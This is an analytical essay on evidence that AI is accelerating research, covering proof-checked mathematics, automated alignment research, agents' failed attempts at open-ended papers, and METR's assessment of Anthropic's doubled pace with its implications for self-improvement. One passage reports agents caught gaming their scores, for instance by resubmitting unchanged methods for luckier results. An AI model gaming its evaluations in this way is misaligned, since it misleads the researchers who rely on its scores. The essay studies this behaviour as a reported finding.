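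Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over more decisions, but they argue that people will then compete on harder ones, because making a decision well gives no advantage once any company can hand it to AI. They see no end to this process because software keeps growing more complex. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who supervises and controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

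This is a reasonable argument for why companies will keep employing engineers, which is the essay's main subject. It has less bearing on speed. If AI chooses the database and people move on to choosing the product, the database decision now takes seconds. The human share of the work shrinks unless the new decisions take as long as the old ones did, and the essay includes no measurements of that. A useful test would track the hours people spend on each release of similar size and quality. If that number fell year after year, people might still be moving to higher-level decisions, but those decisions would be delaying the work less.

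The case for people remaining in charge of delivery rests partly on choice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI became reliable enough to ship important code alone, societies could use law, professional norms and policy to keep people accountable. They regard stories of unsupervised agents deleting a company's database as rare exceptions that make the news because they are unusual, but they admit that nobody has good data on how common poor supervision is. The company with the doubling target is one data point. It doesn't sound reckless, yet the share of its changes that no person had reviewed rose from 11% to 32% within ten months of the announcement.

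## Research projects carried out by AI agents

Research is harder to check than most programming because nobody knows beforehand what the answer will look like. Some research tasks still have an exact measure of success, while others don't specify what counts as a good answer. AI agents have attempted both kinds, and they do far better when they can check their progress against something other than their own judgement.

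### Speeding up training code

The most clearly specified task comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post on how AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

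A clock is close to an ideal verifier for attempts to speed up code, because it takes almost no effort to use and its results are objective. It also registers small gains, which a pass-or-fail test can't. If an agent keeps every change that makes the code 10% faster, 15 such changes make it about 4 times faster, and 42 make it more than 50 times faster. The correctness checks are weaker than the timing, but they are necessary because a program that skipped half its work would also run faster.

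Quick trial and error was not enough by itself. Claude Opus 4 could also write and test code much faster than a person, and it had the same time limit, yet it achieved less than a person can in a working day. Most of the improvement since then probably came from better ideas about what to change. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and that it doesn't measure how much faster real training has become. The figures also don't show how much a person would achieve in a week or with an AI's help, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

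### Machine-checked mathematics

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language that makes every step of an argument explicit. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the collection. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

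About 42% of the 372 results come with a complete Lean proof. Experts have to check the others by reading at least part of the argument in prose, and AI's prose proofs are not fully reliable. OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in a February 2026 challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one answer the company had been confident about was wrong. The day after releasing the October collection, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). It has also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

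Lean can confirm that a proof's conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the problem mathematicians had asked about. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed this for the whole collection. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them.

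Outsiders have done more to check a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros are complex numbers, and OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin sliver of the region where zeros might lie. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, so there is little room for it to differ from the claimed result. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that this result did not come from OpenAI's usual procedure and that people edited the text. Another paper in the release claims that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on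 two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Later checks on other AI proofs show that people still have to compare the formal version with the paper or the original problem. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. In November, five physicists approved OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the formal statement matched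 the problem, and did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis places all the zeros in question on a single line, so proving it goes well beyond the 7/8 result. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians verified every step with several proof-checking programs, but adds that the ability behind such a proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

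Some of these successes seem to come from patient work that people lacked the time for. According to Scientific American, the key step in a result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, and the result came from patience in assembling known pieces rather than deep insight. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

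If Witten is right, either a faster worker or more workers would have been enough. OpenAI says that nearly every paper in the October release came from one agent answering one prompt, but its Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers the single-agent claim unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results.

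### Alignment research with a score

Most AI research can't be scored by a timer or a proof checker, but researchers can sometimes build a usable score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built scores for ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs, lying under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

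The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had therefore closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a zero on any benchmark makes the geometric mean zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring another. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

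The agents never saw the test questions, and for each failure Chen and colleagues also hid one whole benchmark from them. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Using several benchmarks mattered because agents that optimised only one found improvements that did not carry over to others. Monitoring still caught agents cheating to raise their scores in 2.4% of 1,601 records of their work, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result.

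Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, so they lacked the verifier that made the agents effective. They could use AI to find papers and write up an idea, but the idea had to be their own, which makes them weaker competitors than the fully equipped teams Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

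The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and differed only by measurement noise, the best score would be too high by more than 2.5 standard deviations of that noise. On three of the seven failures, the agents had only a low score to beat, because no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

Anthropic describes a contest between human researchers and AI agents on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers achieved about 23% of the possible improvement in a week, while the agents achieved 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

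### Research without a score

An agent asked to write a good research paper has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the findings. The original authors could grade the results as experts on the same questions. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for their own reasoning, and separate computing power for experiments.

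The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven contributors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began reasonably well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but went wrong in testing them. They relied on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, and both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several ways to build a detector, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof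 by example" fallacy.

The agents then handled criticism badly. Over fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unspent.

An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but this helps only if it can tell which changes are improvements and when the whole approach has failed. In the training-code task, agents could get much of that information by timing their runs. Here the agents left some of their budget unused and already had more time than they could use well. Kirgis and colleagues expect that extra time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

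To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. The agent again ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. It did find and use a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from the first agent, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

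Narayanan and Kapoor's group ran this study and discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Those doubts could have influenced which questions they chose and how they read the agents' logs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the human authors had worked for months rather than days. The rejections are still fairly convincing, because the reviewers identified specific faults, many of which the AI reviewers had also found. They don't show what a stronger model would do, and the team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research.

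OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the daily work of OpenAI's researchers over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier produced this figure, which counts anything from a brief hint to a rescue as an intervention.

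### Whether research judgement will stay human

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still choose what to study and decide which results to trust. This could reflect a lasting limit on AI, or AI's judgment could be developing later than its other skills.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher was about to go off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64%.

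Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose poorly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. By these figures, a model would make the better choice overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. The human ideas did not lead to better results. Along with the sensible first hypotheses in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, this suggests that agents can already find a reasonable starting point once somebody has given them a problem. They seem weaker later, when they have to recognise that a result is too thin or an approach has failed.

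This weakness may last, partly because developers may have no good way to train it out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some research tasks are so hard to supervise that errors get past both the agents and the people who check them. Expert opinion is also a poor substitute for an objective measurement such as elapsed time. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A model trained to satisfy such judges would also learn their mistakes. It can also take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

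Kirgis and colleagues see a possible way around this problem. If AI reviewers can reliably judge the quality of research, developers could use their judgments to train better research agents. The reviewers did reject the agents' bad papers, but the study included no good paper by an agent, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people think because most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. It also suggests that "research taste" could resemble explaining why a joke is funny, which models did badly for a while and then learned. This comparison gives only limited support for expecting quick progress, because anyone can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, while research taste takes longer to judge.

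OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. By OpenAI's count, high-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write, though that may partly reflect what people ask them to do.

Agents' scores on choosing the next step are rising, so this ability so far looks more like a lagging skill than a fixed limit. Nobody has comparable measurements over time of how well agents judge a finished piece of open-ended research.

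### Experiments that take weeks

All these projects ran on computers, where experiments are quick. In the work by Chen and colleagues, each test included about half an hour of training, so an agent that thought instantly could have tested at most 96 methods in 48 hours. The five agents tested about 150 between them, or 30 each. If each test had required growing cells for four weeks, 30 tests in a row would have taken more than two years.

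Anthropic expects the skills of automated AI researchers to carry over to other sciences, and thinks AI might make clinical trials more productive. It concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

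## The pace of AI development inside Anthropic

Individual research projects can't show whether a whole company improves its models faster because it uses AI. The company's researchers might run many more experiments without making faster progress, if the extra experiments were the least useful ones. AI research is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, because it is valuable, much of it is open-ended, and the better AI it produces would help with other work.

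The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, which also ran the trials of AI coding tools, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was the main reason.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists what Anthropic shared with them, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and regularly met two Anthropic researchers who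 specialise in measuring the speed-up. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

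METR was free to state its main conclusions, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence. Both facts make the conclusion more believable than a company's claim about itself, but neither lets an outsider repeat the analysis.

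### A doubled rate on one index

The main public figure comes from a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's method resembles chess ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and expects the model to score

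1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Once every new model scores 98% on a test, that test no longer separates them, and harder tests take over. The index can therefore follow progress for longer than any single benchmark.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is a little more cautious, saying the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3.

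The estimate has grown as newer models have been added to the data. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 times by including models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October.

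Thezvi finds the acceleration convincing but concedes that the released models alone could also suggest that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and the underlying pace never changed. A jump and a lasting acceleration are easy to confuse after only a year, because a line fitted through a jump also slopes steeply. Another year of scores would help distinguish them, because the index would keep climbing at the new rate if the pace has doubled, but return to the old rate if Mythos was a single jump.

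The estimated acceleration depends just as much on the earlier rate, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if the normal rate had been 13 points a year instead of 10, a current rate of 19 would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times.

The index is also limited because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, which is why METR restricts its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Anyone who holds the feedback claim would expect AI to improve fastest at such tasks, so a doubled rate of improvement on them doesn't imply a doubled rate at negotiating or running a shop. But this limit applies to what the new models can do, and much less to the work that produced them, which includes thinking of ideas, designing experiments and working out why a training run failed. If AI sped up that work, it helped with much more than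 passing tests.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, lists signs that some growth rates have recently risen further and evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind this, so the public can't see most of the evidence for the guess.

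METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing, but no faster than before. Higher spending was the obvious alternative explanation, because AI developers have been spending more on chips every year and models trained with more computing power are usually better.

Some questions about spending remain. Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and Anthropic needs it to run the AI agents that help them. If an agent's work is valuable only because thousands of copies run around the clock, then what is counted as "due to AI" is partly due to buying more AI labour. Spending could also affect the index, since McFadyen and colleagues found that models often score higher with a larger budget for each answer. METR had data on how much the agents spent on benchmark tasks, but readers can't see whether equalising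 the budgets would change the result.

In METR's favour, its researchers had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research researcher who has written a lot about this question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing private data may still be wrong, but they probably weren't looking for confirmation.

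### What Anthropic had told the public

In August, Anthropic published a risk report that described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but less than a doubling. METR read both this report and a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

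A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) summarises the two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, overall progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

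In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

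Cotra's reading is reasonable, but others are possible. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. An acceleration of 1.3 times, which METR would not find surprising, would fall well short of the policy's threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to the policy.

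### Twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

Part of the explanation is probably that people overestimate the gain. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down but they believed afterwards that it had cut their working time by 20%. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, the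 framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It considers the new polls very weak evidence too.

In another study from May, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. Even an accurate estimate of the first can overstate the second. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour that would otherwise have taken her a 40-hour week. She worked 40 times faster, but if she would never have spent a week on it, she gained much less than a week of useful work. Such tasks raise people's estimates of their own speed because they are the tasks AI does best.

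There would still be a gap if the 12-fold figure were exactly right. On the bottleneck formula, making a share p of the work 12 times faster doubles the overall pace when

1 / ((1 − p) + p/12) = 2

which gives p of about 55%. This is only an illustration. The 12 comes from casual polls, and METR's range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3, would put p anywhere between 25% and 73%. The formula also describes a fixed job with steps that follow one another. AI research has no fixed list of steps, and researchers with fast assistants choose different experiments.

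### Working backwards from the index

Cotra asks how much faster researchers would have to work for the models to improve twice as fast. She treats progress as the result of training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. For example, if compute and algorithms each used to contribute 1 unit of growth, doubling the total from 2 to 4 would require algorithms to contribute 3. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

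Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, in a standard economic formula where

research effort = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour. The formula's result depends heavily on the weight given to labour, as the table shows. The middle row uses Cotra's assumption, and the other rows use different exponents.

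| Weight of labour | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 27 |
| One half | 4 | 9 |
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |

She then adjusts for good ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She guesses that after several months at that pace, Anthropic needs about 10 times the labour. She finds this surprisingly close to the employees' own figure of 12.

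The agreement shows that the two figures can both be true, but it is weak confirmation of either because it depends on the weight given to labour. Someone who chose two thirds would expect a smaller uplift and conclude that the staff were exaggerating, while someone who chose one third might conclude that the staff were too modest.

Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. She distinguishes this from giving every researcher nine new colleagues, since a team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same uplift by hiring any number of people. This is Bostrom's speed superintelligence, except that it consists of people with tools. If she is right, speed is extremely valuable in at least one large field with many open-ended problems. But nobody has observed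 this speedup, and Cotra infers its size from a simple model and a partly secret estimate.

### What the amount of code shows

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He says that colleagues disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

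In a simple model where coding has a weight of one third in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one quarter, output rises by a factor of about 1.7.

Kwa's result depends on his assumptions that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that agents write no more code than people do for the same job. Evidence from GitHub makes this doubtful, because interactive agents increased lines of code there far more than they increased releases. If Anthropic's code had become twice as long for the same job, the simple model's gain would fall from 2 to 1.6.

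### Delegation, automation and progress

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on how they classified Claude's role.

Even if that 26% of the work took no time, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. For the pace to double, most of the gain would have to come from the remaining work, where people lead and AI assists. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

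Anthropic may have shown that people using current tools far outperform the same people using older ones, but it has not shown that AI does research better than a person using tools. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the first claim more easily, because they have always described AI as a tool that increases human power. Their statement that human speed limits are irrelevant in most areas is harder to defend, because the tool seems to help largely by removing those limits.

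Narayanan objected in a Substack note in September 2026 that people confuse delegating tasks to AI, automating research, making faster progress, and setting off an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement. Anthropic's 26% measures delegation. The delegated work would count as automated only if the company no longer needed people to supervise it. METR's index measures progress. Neither measure shows that an intelligence explosion has begun.

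Thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who is quick to predict automation by extending Anthropic's figures on delegation. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to come near full automation by the end of that year. The figures cover only six months, and Claude has presumably taken over the easiest work first, so a curve fitted to the first quarter of the work can't show how hard the last quarter will be.

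Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that more research need not mean more progress. Their July 2025 newsletter essay *Could AI slow science?* describes a "production-progress paradox": scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures progress stayed level or slowed. They compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a road when the delay comes from a toll booth. AI might even slow progress, they argue, by leading researchers to follow whatever it makes easy and neglect slower work that leads to new understanding.

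The paradox is a strong objection to treating merged code, or the share of work that Claude leads, as progress. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, because METR measured how much the models improved, not how many experiments Anthropic ran. To apply it there, a critic has to argue that a higher index score isn't real progress either. That could be true, since developers may be improving models mainly at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. A good check would be whether companies outside the AI industry also get twice as much additional use out of each year's models, which the index doesn't measure.

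### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra warns in the post that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". That extrapolation may not hold, because a doubled pace could level off instead of leading to further doublings. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed this problem in a July 2026 note for METR about a new paper that models AI's effect on AI research. The paper examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

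Whether AI progress speeds up depends on whether research effort grows faster than the effort each new improvement requires. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI also doubles the total research effort, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last because the easy ideas have gone. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months, the one after that takes 6.75, and so on. Infinitely many of these intervals would total only 48 months, so progress would speed up until it hit some limit outside the model. If each doubling instead took three times as much effort as the last, the intervals would be 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down.

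If better AI doubles the labour but the compute for experiments stays fixed, total effort in Cotra's formula rises by a factor of only 1.41. With ideas getting harder to find at the same rate as in the first example, the second doubling then takes about 12.7 months instead of 9. Progress slowly decelerates instead of accelerating, even though AI is just as good at research as before.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research organisation Forethought uses the same kind of loop to work out what METR's findings imply. He asks how much extra labour better AI provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much better AI becomes as a result. He changed his mind most about the labour, because useful research labour seems to have risen sharply while the index made only about two years' worth of progress. He would have expected such a rise to need much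 more progress.

He changed his mind only slightly about the effect of that labour. Models improved faster even though training compute did not speed up, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in compute. This evidence doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so even researchers who think much faster could not discover them without larger training runs.

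Davidson points out that people who doubt METR's explanation, that AI caused the faster progress, may still have a reason to expect a stronger loop. If AI did not cause it, something else did, and unless that was hiring or more compute for experiments, improving AI must have become easier than people thought. A given effort would then improve AI more, which would strengthen the loop at a different place.

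METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for both training and experiments that might stop progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was.

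Davidson sees the findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards, which he says "could still go either way". The extrapolation in Cotra's post needs the loop to be strong, but the claim that speed matters only in narrow domains could be false even if the loop is weak. If compute capped AI research at several times its present pace, there would be no explosion, but faster work would still have made a large difference in a field that few people would call narrow.
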